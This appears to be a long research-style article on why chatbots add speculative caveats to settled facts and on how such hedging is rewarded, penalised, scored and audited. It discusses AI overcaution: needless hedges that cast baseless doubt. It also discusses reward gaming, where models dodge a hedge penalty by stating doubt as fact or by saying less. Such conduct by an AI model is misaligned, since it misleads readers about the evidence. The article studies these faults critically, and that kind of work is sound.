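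None of these studies varied how easily a rater could check the answer, or how sensitive the topic was. To test the account, an experiment could give raters three explanations of each settled finding, one without a caveat, one with a grounded caveat and one with a speculative caveat. Half the raters would also get an expert's answer to check against, and half the topics would be politically sensitive. If the account is right, speculative caveats would lose when raters have the expert's answer, and would do best when raters have only their own judgement on a sensitive topic.

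Detecting a slight preference would take a fairly large study. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 780 comparisons in each condition. In the datasets of Zhou and colleagues, hedged texts won 47% of the time, and detecting a preference that slight would take about 2,200 comparisons in each condition.

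Researchers could then score the same pairs with a reward model, and count speculative caveats in a chatbot's explanations before and after RLHF. If raters and the reward model both gave explanations with these caveats lower scores, the caveats would have to come from somewhere else, such as the research articles and news stories in the pretraining data. If raters gave those explanations lower scores but the reward model gave them higher ones, the problem would be in the reward model, and instructing raters differently wouldn't help much.

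### Written rules and instructions

Some developers influence how a chatbot hedges through published rules as well as RLHF, and these rules mostly discourage speculative caveats. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic lists needless caveats among the signs of an overcautious answer. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to state clear empirical facts plainly even when some people won't welcome them. It also says that being even-handed on contested questions doesn't justify false balance.

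OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, recommends expressing uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This is close to the condition that a caveat be consequential. The first version, from 2024, also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Without "no answer", this is the order that the five reward models' scores did not follow.

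Good rules don't guarantee good behaviour, though. Telling contractors to reward epistemic humility was also sensible, but it may have produced the answer about the pumpkin. Under a rule against needless caveats, a rater or an AI judge still has to decide which caveats are needed, and if they judge by tone, the rule may have little effect.

Tests of political even-handedness could push models towards more caveats. In 2025, Anthropic published a test that sends a model matched requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. Among other things, it grades whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. This is usually worth measuring for a question about tax policy, because informed people disagree and readers benefit from knowing why. But many political topics include settled facts. An answer about climate policy should acknowledge disagreement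 over a carbon tax, but a model that has learned to acknowledge the other side everywhere might also add that some people question whether humans are warming the climate.

Judgements of how much an answer hedges can also be unreliable. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine AI models scored answers on a scale from the same test, which runs from 1 for the most direct to 5 for the most hedged. When a user falsely claimed that other reviewers disagreed, the models changed about a third of their scores by two or more points. They were much steadier when nobody challenged them, and training wouldn't normally involve such challenges. Still, scores that change this easily are a weak basis for rewarding or penalising hedges.

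Businesses that build products on these models, often called operators, can add their own instructions. A company worried about lawsuits might tell a chatbot to avoid definite claims, and the user usually won't see the instruction. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered 40 questions with and without a requirement to use hedging language, and GPT-4o compared the answers. The requirement reduced the models' comprehensiveness scores by 26.4% and 26.8%.

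The models could have hedged every sentence without leaving anything out, so caution didn't require the loss. The loss probably wasn't specific to hedging either. Telling the models to skip their opening pleasantries led to a loss of 17.6% for Llama and 40.4% for Qwen, and banning commas led to a larger loss for both. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that an unusual demand on style makes these models plan a shorter answer. When the models wrote freely first and then rewrote the text to avoid commas or the word "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length and Qwen kept 59%, up from 49% and 13%.

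A hedging instruction could harm readers in two ways. It adds doubt that reflects the operator's legal worries rather than the evidence, and it may lead the model to leave out the details that a grounded caveat needs. An operator who wants cautious wording could try having the model write the full explanation first and add caveats afterwards, although the researchers tested rewriting only for banned words and punctuation.

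### Penalising every hedge

If models hedge too much, a developer could subtract points for hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this as part of a method for training models to describe images. A second AI model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image, and counts the errors. Counting errors encourages the captioning model to hedge, since "a red or orange awning" is harder to mark wrong than "a red awning". This resembles the last row of the payoff table, where a caveat protects a wrong answer.

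The designers responded with two safeguards. They instructed the judge to treat a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim, but to accept it when the image really is ambiguous. This comes close to asking whether the hedge is grounded. They also added an automatic penalty, which counts words and phrases from a fixed list and ignores the image entirely. If a caption contains $n$ listed hedges and has a free allowance of $q$, its reward $R$ becomes

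$$R\times e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n-q)}$$

The allowance is one hedge for every full 90 words. Each extra hedge cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges leave about 61% of it. This may be a tolerable way to stop a model from hedging everything in captions of 150 to 300 words, which are allowed one to three hedges, but it would work badly on explanations. The list of hedges includes "may be" and "possibly", but also "about", "around" and "approximately", which often just mark a rounded number.

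The tides explanation, for example, has 62 words, so it is allowed no hedges without a penalty. It accurately describes the Sun's effect as "about half as strong" as the Moon's. The table shows how much of the reward each version of the explanation would keep.

| Version of the tides explanation | Listed hedges | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| With "about" deleted | 0 | 100% |
| As written | 1 | 90% |
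| Plus "The shape of the coastline makes local tides differ from this simple picture" | 1 | 90% |
| Plus "The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests" | 2 | 82% |
| Plus "Current theory does not fully explain the tides" | 1 | 90% |

The penalty catches the original speculative caveat, but a model can avoid it by stating the same baseless doubt as fact, which is worse for the reader. The model can also get a higher reward by deleting "about", which makes the explanation slightly less accurate. A short answer containing "This drug may be unsafe for people with kidney disease" would get a 10% penalty, even if a trial had found exactly that risk. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may learn to hedge in ways its word list doesn't catch.

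A model can also avoid errors by saying less. When the researchers had the judge give each caption a single overall score instead, the trained models made fewer false claims but left out more facts, and their captions became much shorter. Penalising hedges doesn't prevent this, because short captions contain few hedges. If explanations were scored the same way, training could favour answers that omit grounded caveats along with other content.

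The opposite problem, reward models that dislike all hedges, may be easier to correct. Fein and colleagues did it by editing the reward model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that it computes for each answer before it produces a score. They averaged these numbers over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that mostly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ for every new answer:

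$$h_{\text{new}} = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Reducing the hedge's effect on the score gave more weight to the reward model's information about the answer itself. The reward model now generally scored plain wording higher when it could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher when it couldn't. So a correction can improve where hedges appear without considering the grounds for each one, provided the reward model has some information about which answers are right.

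To judge speculative caveats on settled claims, the reward model would also need information about the caveat. Bharadwaj and colleagues taught reward models this sort of distinction with only about 1,000 extra comparisons in which a vague answer was marked as worse. The models then favored vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their overall quality barely changed. A developer could do the same with caveats, using pairs in which the tides explanation with the coastline sentence is preferred to the one with the sentence about current theory. Some of the speculative caveats in these pairs should contain no listed hedges, and some of the grounded ones should contain several, or the reward model might only learn to count words like "may".

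## Comparing a caveat with the model's own confidence

To train a model to drop unneeded hedges, developers first need a way to find them that doesn't rely on counting words like "may". One approach is to ask the model the same question many times. If it gives the same answer every time, a hedge on that answer doesn't reflect uncertainty in the model. If the answers keep changing, stating one without a hedge hides the model's uncertainty.

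Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split an answer into assertions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how certain the assertion sounds, which they define as the probability a reader would assign to it after reading only the answer. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two:

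$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

### Where the two numbers come from

A second language model acts as a judge of wording. It sees a few scored examples, then extracts the assertions from an answer and rates how decisive each one is. To measure confidence, the researchers have the first model answer the question again $k$ times, usually 20, and the judge checks each new answer for contradictions:

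$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict }A}{k}$$

If the original answer was that Barack Obama was born in 1961, then "August 4, 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" both agree with it, and "1962" contradicts it.

The judge's ratings of decisiveness are the weaker of the two measurements. Yona and colleagues found that the ratings generally agreed with a survey of the probabilities people attach to phrases like "highly likely". But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the same set-up on 300 hedged answers and found that its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.21. Their own version reached 0.67, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.88 with a newer judge. Small differences between older faithfulness scores therefore don't mean much.

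Here is an example with invented numbers, for an answer about tides that makes three assertions:

| Assertion | Contradicted by | Confidence | Decisiveness | Decisiveness minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Moon may be the main cause of the tides" | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| "The Sun's effect is about half as strong" | 1 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "The tidal range in your harbour is 4.2 metres" | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |

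$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{0.50+0+0.40}{3}=0.70$$

The score of 0.70 doesn't show that two of the assertions have opposite faults. The first, about the Moon, has an unnecessary hedge, and the third, about the harbour, is missing one. An instruction to hedge less might fix the first and make the third worse. The signs in the last column distinguish the two faults, but the signed gaps nearly cancel out when averaged (the average is −0.03), so a study of unneeded hedges should report the negative gaps separately.

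### What a score of 0.5 means

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers favours models tested on easy questions. If a model always sounds completely certain, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8 without ever hedging. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results, so that each band counts equally.

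Under this version, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5. A model that chooses at random between complete certainty and complete doubt also averages 0.5, so the researchers treat 0.5 as the score for hedging unrelated to confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models as of May 2026 and conclude that the models' wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence.

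Even that may be generous. Suppose a model uses the same decisiveness $d$ for everything it writes. Averaged over all levels of confidence $c$, its score is

$$\int_0^1\bigl(1-|d-c|\bigr)\,dc=\tfrac12+d(1-d)$$

This is 0.5 when $d$ is 1, but 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. A model that wrote "possibly" in every sentence would beat most leading models, although its hedges would carry no information. Hedging that ignores confidence can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. The score therefore rewards reflexive hedging, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect it.

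A correlation between decisiveness and confidence doesn't have this problem, because constant hedging can't produce one. Liu and colleagues calculated this correlation for 16 models, using each model's averages across sets of questions and prompts. It was weak at best for 14 of them, between −0.22 and 0.23.

The judge interprets hedges as people do, but a model might have its own consistent code, such as always using "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models. They calculated the average confidence behind each phrase a model used, counting plain statements as one more phrase. The averages were close together, with a standard deviation that was typically 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

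The phrases kept roughly the same order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain statements. Without the plain statements, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So readers may learn something about the model's confidence from the presence of a hedge, but very little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

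### Calibration and discrimination

Faithfulness compares a caveat's wording with the model's confidence, but it doesn't measure whether that confidence is trustworthy. Yona and colleagues (2026) divide that question into calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

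Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first is 60% confident in every answer. The second is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confident in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the first model's confidence doesn't help find its 40 mistakes, while 35 of the second model's 40 mistakes are among its low-confidence answers. The first model's AUROC is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing, while the second's is 0.81.

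So the first model could attach "probably" to every answer and be calibrated, but its readers still wouldn't know which answers to check.

Models' internal confidence seems more informative than their wording. The 2026 paper reports that confidence signals extracted from models mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Sadi and colleagues measured only 0.56 for hedges that models wrote unprompted, but they used different models and questions.

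Better wording would still leave hedges on many true statements. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend giving doubtful answers with a hedge. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, 60 of those hedges will be on correct answers. The hedges accurately reflect the model's confidence, but a reader could easily mistake them for doubts about the facts.

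### Prompting and training for faithfulness

The easiest way to improve faithfulness is to change the instructions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts that describe a model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They call this metacognitive prompting, after metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 when asked only to express uncertainty and 0.75 with the metacognitive prompts.

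Prompts that kept the examples of hedges but dropped the description scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from hedging vocabulary. A model could also score 0.75 just by writing "possibly" everywhere, so the score alone doesn't show that the new hedges were in the right places.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models on their own answers instead. The procedure has three steps:

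1. The model answers each training question 10 times.
2. A program measures how far the answers agree, and looks up a matching phrase in a table based on how people interpret such phrases. For example, confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely".
3. Another model works the phrase into each answer, and the first model trains on the results.

The training doesn't require correct answers, because it only teaches the model to report its own consistency. On PopQA, training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking it to express uncertainty gave 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. The trained model used all nine phrases in the table, from "impossible" to "certain", so it wasn't hedging everything equally. It scored about as well on two other sets of questions.

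Training the model to add missing hedges also produced some unnecessary ones. Where training made the wording less faithful, the largest drops were on questions where the model had high confidence, because it now sounded less sure than it should.

One of the paper's examples is the question of who directed the film *Anything Else*. Before training, the model correctly answered Woody Allen. When asked to express uncertainty, it gave the same name but added that it was "uncertain if he was the sole director". Nothing in the question suggests a second director, so this looks much like a speculative caveat produced by a request for honesty. After training, the model wrote that Allen "very likely" directed the film.

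Reinforcement learning has given the best results so far. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how consistent the model's answers were. Among the more faithful answers, they gave extra weight to those whose faithfulness the model had predicted accurately. A second model then turned the confidence scores into words.

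The revised average covers only the range of confidence a model actually shows, because some of the ten original bands can be empty. On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B rose after training from 0.60 to 0.84 with numerical scores and to 0.82 with confidence expressed in words. Even with metacognitive prompts, GPT-5 reached only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. On PopQA, the trained models did well even at low confidence, where the untrained ones had systematically struggled, so uniform hedging can't explain the improvement.

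Training a model to reason at length before answering can make its hedging less faithful to its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained this way. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's text fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from the probabilities it gave to each next word, rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The reasoning version's text contained more self-questioning and correction, although the model was no less confident. Metacognitive prompts didn't improve the faithfulness of the reasoning models tested. These figures cover the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so they don't show that the final explanations contained more caveats.

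The same experiments cast doubt on whether a model has a single level of confidence. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated by resampling. The same hedge could therefore count as unnecessary under one method and justified under the other.

### When the caveat is a sentence of its own

The formula works best for a hedge inside a claim, such as "The Moon may be the main cause of the tides". A separate sentence like "The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests" is harder to score, because a judge could extract it as another assertion, with a decisiveness of about 0.5. Suppose that none of the 20 new answers mentions any such complication. The confidence then depends on how the method treats silence:

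| An answer that doesn't mention the caveat counts as | Confidence | Most faithful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not contradicting it | 1.0 | "The full explanation is more complex than current theory suggests" |
| Neither supporting nor contradicting it | 0.5 | The caveat as written |
| Not supporting it | 0 | A denial that the theory is incomplete |

The first row follows the rule that Yona and colleagues use, under which the model would score higher if it stated the baseless doubt as fact. In *MetaFaith*, the judge decides whether each new answer supports the assertion, and a verdict of "n/a" counts as half. That could produce the second row, where the speculative caveat is scored as perfectly faithful. Adding the caveat to the earlier answer about tides would raise that answer's score from 0.70 to about 0.78.

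Yona and colleagues built their method for short answers with a single assertion, so this problem arises when the method is extended to explanations. One way round it is to use their definition of decisiveness, which depends on the whole answer. The judge could estimate how likely a reader would be to believe that the Moon is the main cause of the tides, with and without the caveat. If the estimate was lower with the caveat and the model's confidence in the claim was 1.0, the caveat would count as an unnecessary hedge wherever it appeared in the answer.

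### The model's doubt and the scientists' doubt

A perfectly faithful model can still mislead people about science, because it can be unsure of a settled fact or sure about an open question. The table gives an honest sentence for each combination:

| | The model gives the same answer every time | The model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | "The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the ocean tides." | "Oceanographers know how strong the Sun's effect is. I think it's about half the Moon's, but I may be misremembering." |
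| **Open** | "Researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics work. One leading explanation is that they act on proteins in nerve cells." | "Researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics work, and I'm not sure I can describe the main explanations correctly." |

Suppose a model always gives the same mechanism for how anaesthetics work and never mentions that the mechanism is disputed. The formula gives the model the highest score for stating that mechanism as fact. If the model wrote "may" instead, the formula would count the word as an unnecessary hedge, even though the evidence justifies it.

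The formula correctly favors a hedge when the model is unsure of a settled fact, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of hedge. "I may be misremembering" and "scientists are not certain" could both have a decisiveness of 0.5, though only the first is true. In the sentence about Woody Allen, "very likely" may have fairly reported the model's consistency, but it suggests that the director's identity is uncertain, when the film's credits settle it. Yona and colleagues (2026) accept that a single confidence score isn't enough, and list tracing the source of a model's uncertainty as an open problem.

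A model's answers probably do vary on many open questions, because the text it was trained on contains several competing answers. But later training tends to make models more confident, so a model could settle on one side of a live dispute. Obscure facts cause the opposite error, where a model's answers vary even though the fact is settled, because it may have seen that fact only once or twice. The studies provide little evidence about open questions, since the 2024 experiments used only questions with a single correct answer and the 2026 paper sets contested claims aside.

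Even a confident model with a correct answer may need a caveat. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about how to bring on a sneeze that won't come. DeepSeek-V3.1 consistently chose the expected answer, to look directly into sunlight, but hedged it with phrases like "not completely confident". The faithfulness formula, which compares the wording with the model's confidence, would mark that hedge as unnecessary. It wouldn't show that the answer failed to mention that only about a quarter of people sneeze in response to bright light, or that looking directly at the Sun can damage the eyes.

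## Checking caveats against the evidence and against readers

A checker needs to know something about sneezing to notice what DeepSeek-V3.1 left out of its answer. Researchers can calculate faithfulness without such knowledge, but it takes more work to measure how a caveat compares with the state of the science, or whether people who read it end up better informed.

Scientists have some experience checking caveats against the evidence, because large groups of them have had to agree on how to word their doubts. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, both have written rules for this.

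### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

An IPCC report has hundreds of authors, who could easily use "likely" to mean different things. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them a common procedure. Authors first judge the strength of the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and the level of agreement across the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). They use both judgments to choose a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also quantify the uncertainty, they use a separate likelihood scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%.

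The wording becomes more precise as the evidence improves. Authors who know only whether something will rise or fall give a level of confidence if they can. Those who can estimate a range give its probability, and those who have a full distribution report its percentiles. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they simply don't know. Chatbots often use "may" both for a probability in that range and for not knowing.

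Each key finding also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind it. Readers can look there to see why a finding has only medium confidence. Authors should reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and explain carefully why they included them, which keeps far-fetched possibilities out of the text. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding without a qualifier, as the IPCC did with human-caused warming in 2021.

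### "Probably" and "may" in medicine

People who review medical trials often use GRADE to rate the evidence for each effect of a treatment. They lower the rating for specific weaknesses, such as badly run trials, results that conflict, patients who differ from the ones of interest, wide confidence intervals, or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, matched each rating to a form of words. For an imaginary drug with a moderate effect on pain, the options include these:

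| Certainty of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | "The drug reduces pain" |
| Moderate | "The drug probably reduces pain" |
| Low | "The drug may reduce pain" |
| Very low | "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on pain" |

The best-supported findings get no hedge, as at the IPCC. Separate words describe the size of the effect, so a small but certain benefit is written as "reduces pain slightly", without "may".

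One of their examples is a review of whether waiving fees leads more people to have cataract surgery. Uptake was 1.94 times as high without fees, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.31. The reviewers rated the certainty as low because the evidence was indirect and imprecise, so the correct wording is that waiving fees "may" increase uptake.

The word "may" doesn't tell the reader which weakness led to the rating. Santesso and colleagues describe an earlier version in which the wording depended partly on the reason, but the developers simplified it to one set of words for each of the four levels. A reader of a medical review can find the reason in an accompanying table. A chatbot's answer usually has no such table, so the answer itself has to include the reason, for example:

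> Waiving fees may lead more people to have cataract surgery, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The increase could be as small as 14% or as large as 231%.

People who commented on the draft wordings also objected to "we are uncertain", because readers could misinterpret it, and suggested "the evidence is uncertain" instead. A chatbot's caveat has the same problem when it doesn't make clear whether the doubt is the chatbot's or the scientists'. But most of the 110 people who took the survey were specialists in reviews or guidelines, so the results show which wordings experts accept rather than what patients understand.

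The two systems also use some of the same words differently. GRADE uses "likely", as an alternative to "probably", for moderate certainty, while the IPCC uses it for a probability of at least 66%. A model's training data probably includes both uses, along with many looser ones.

### What the public reads into the words

Budescu and colleagues tested how well people outside the IPCC understand its probability terms. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, they surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability above 90%. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

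Only 27% of people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The figure rose to 40% when the text also gave the probabilities as numbers. This is a useful improvement for very little effort, but most people still misread the terms.

A writer can therefore follow the rules exactly and still leave readers with too much doubt. If a claim is 90% likely to be true but a reader takes the wording to mean 70%, the reader thinks it has a 30% chance of being false instead of 10%. This gap is proportionally largest for the best-supported claims, so the rule about stating overwhelming findings as fact matters even more for the public than for experts.

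Giving probabilities as numbers may also reduce the impression that scientists disagree. In a further experiment, Juanchich and colleagues, who found that "unlikely" suggests a dispute, showed 802 UK residents projections attributed to the IPCC. Participants thought more scientists would agree that warming had a "small probability" or a 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C than that it was "unlikely" to reach 3°C. The IPCC's sixth report uses "likely" 26 times more often than "unlikely", so the problem affects relatively few of its statements, but a chatbot's explanations may not have the same proportions.

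### Can models judge the state of the science?

Rules about wording won't help a model much if it can't tell strong evidence from weak. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested this ability using the confidence labels in the IPCC's latest reports. They collected 8,094 sentences that end with a label, removed the label, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. On a test set of 300 sentences, GPT-4 was right 47% of the time after seeing one example of each level. Guessing would give 25%, and three people without expertise in climate science got about 36%.

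Lacombe and colleagues emphasise that the models overrated weak findings. GPT-4's results also suggest the opposite error for strong ones. If the four levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, its average rating rose by only 0.32 for each step up in the IPCC's rating, and its ratings were 0.08 too high overall. Assuming a straight line and equal weight for the four levels, its average rating for a finding at level $x$ was about

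$$1.5+0.08+0.32\,(x-1.5)$$

This gives 1.1 for low-confidence findings, slightly above "medium", and 2.1 for very-high-confidence findings, slightly above "high". GPT-4 rated findings too close to the middle of the scale, as the public does when interpreting the IPCC's terms. An explanation based on such ratings would overstate the certainty of weak findings and hedge strong ones unnecessarily.

GPT-4 may also have relied more on recall of its training data than on judgment. Its ratings followed the IPCC's more closely for the physical science report than for the two later reports. The physical science report came out before the training cutoff of GPT-3.5, a model from the same period. But the later reports cover impacts and policy, so the subject matter could also explain the difference.

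*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, barely better than GPT-4 two years earlier, but 89.3% of the time when it could search the web. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer made it more confident and less accurate.

The result with search is a weaker test of judgement, because the IPCC's reports are online and print the label right after the sentence. But looking up what the experts concluded is often the best a chatbot can do, and a grounded caveat usually depends on a fact that somebody has to look up. The result doesn't show how well a model would do on questions no panel has rated. Much stronger models have also come out since.

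ClimateX also leaves out any finding that the IPCC stated as plain fact, because the researchers collected only sentences with a confidence label. Speculative caveats do the most harm when added to such findings. A model that correctly labels a sentence as "very high confidence" might still add a stock doubt when it explains the same finding to a beginner.

### What other tests count

In the hedging test from Google DeepMind, Madras and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to search for kinds of disputed question that GPT-4o mini answers without hedging. A program checked each answer for hedging words. The goal was to find topics where more than 33% of answers contained none, and the researchers then checked each pattern with 100 new questions.

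Their search method found about 12 such patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up. So GPT-4o mini states disputed claims without hedging words on some topics. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, they got 7.5 patterns per run, and on average fewer than one held up. Reading a model's answers is therefore a better way to learn how it uses caveats than asking it.

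Besides leaving out settled topics, the test scores caveats by counting words from a list, which can misjudge answers. "Historians disagree about why Bronze Age civilisations collapsed" is a good caveat, but the program would count it as overconfident if it contained no word on the list. The program would pass an answer that states a disputed cause as fact and says "possibly" about something unrelated. If a better judge of caveats replaced the word count, the search method could be useful in reverse, to find settled topics on which a model adds doubt.

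OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades answers in 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by physicians instead of word lists. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. A criterion can require a particular warning, such as when a symptom needs urgent care, so the test can detect when a grounded caveat is missing. It is less suited to detecting speculative caveats, because there may be no criterion that penalizes a baseless doubt no physician anticipated. The theme's overall score also combines hedging with accuracy and other qualities, so two models with opposite faults could get the same score.

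*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) had three people with relevant education rate each answer to a climate question on eight qualities, including how well it conveyed uncertainty. GPT-4 averaged 4.34 for clarity but only 2.73 for uncertainty. When its instructions described the qualities, uncertainty rose to 2.92 and clarity fell to 4.24. One score for a whole answer can't show whether it expressed too much doubt, too little, or doubt about the wrong claim. But the study does show that people can rate a reasonable number of such texts, which any check against the evidence requires.

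### How an audit could work

An audit that detects speculative caveats has to include settled claims, and somebody has to judge each caveat by its content. It could go as follows:

1. **Choose the claims.** Take 100 settled and 100 open claims, in pairs from the same field. One pair could be that general anaesthetics make people unconscious (settled) and that they do so by acting on one particular protein (open).
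2. **List the known limits.** Before seeing any answers, specialists write down what a good explanation of each claim should warn about.
3. **Collect explanations.** Ask each model an ordinary question about each claim, several times, without mentioning uncertainty.
4. **Extract the caveats.** Mark every word or sentence that limits a claim or casts doubt on it, and note which claim a reader would connect it to.
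5. **Label them.** Judge whether each caveat is specific, supported and consequential.
6. **Check the reasons.** Look up any study, group of patients or dispute that the caveat mentions.
7. **Measure agreement.** Have at least two people label the same caveats separately, and report how often they agree.

For the first step, the auditors can take settled claims from findings that the IPCC states as fact or that reviewers rate as high certainty in GRADE. They should include some obscure ones, since a model may have learned to write plainly about famous cases like vaccines but still hedge about the tides. Open claims are harder to choose, because most fields have no panel that rates them. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers one approach. An AI model read highly cited papers on superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials,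 and scored how strongly each paper supported each of nine rival mechanisms. Among the 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism, support was spread over several and shifted as researchers discovered new materials.

A map like this can show that a question is open, but it shouldn't be used to decide which answer is right. Cheng and colleagues point out that a mechanism with few papers isn't necessarily wrong. The scores also changed more when the researchers switched AI models than when they reworded the instructions, so a specialist should confirm each choice.

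A list of hedging words would miss many caveats, so a model could do the first pass of the fourth step. People would check a sample of its work, including some sentences it didn't mark. Caveats about the memory of the model that wrote the explanation, like "I may be misremembering", need a separate category because a textbook can't show whether they are justified.

The sixth step catches caveats that only look grounded. "A 2019 trial found no benefit in older patients" is specific and would matter a lot, but it fails this step if the trial doesn't exist. A specialist should also look for an unstated reason behind a bare "may" before calling it speculative. The auditors can then record separately whether a reason exists and whether the answer gives it.

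The raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and they should write down their labels before discussing them. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that IPCC authors also record their individual judgments before discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. AI help carries a similar risk. Bulian and colleagues found that raters noticed more problems when they saw a critique written by GPT-4, but that the critiques also influenced them in other ways. Raters could label each caveat before seeing the critique.

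Simple agreement can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters each label 200 caveats and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. If each calls 80% of the caveats grounded, they would agree on 68% by chance alone ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). Cohen's kappa, which Lacombe and colleagues also used to compare models with the IPCC, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.53$$

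Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.53 is only moderate. In this example, each rater calls 40 caveats speculative, but only 25 caveats get that label from both raters. Reporting only the 85% would hide the disagreement over the caveats that the audit is meant to find.

### Two models and two ways of counting

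Here are invented results for two models, counting a claim if the explanation has at least one caveat on it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Open claims with a caveat | 70 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Settled claims with a caveat | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Difference | 10 points | 57 points |
| Chance that a claim with a caveat is open | 54% | 89% |

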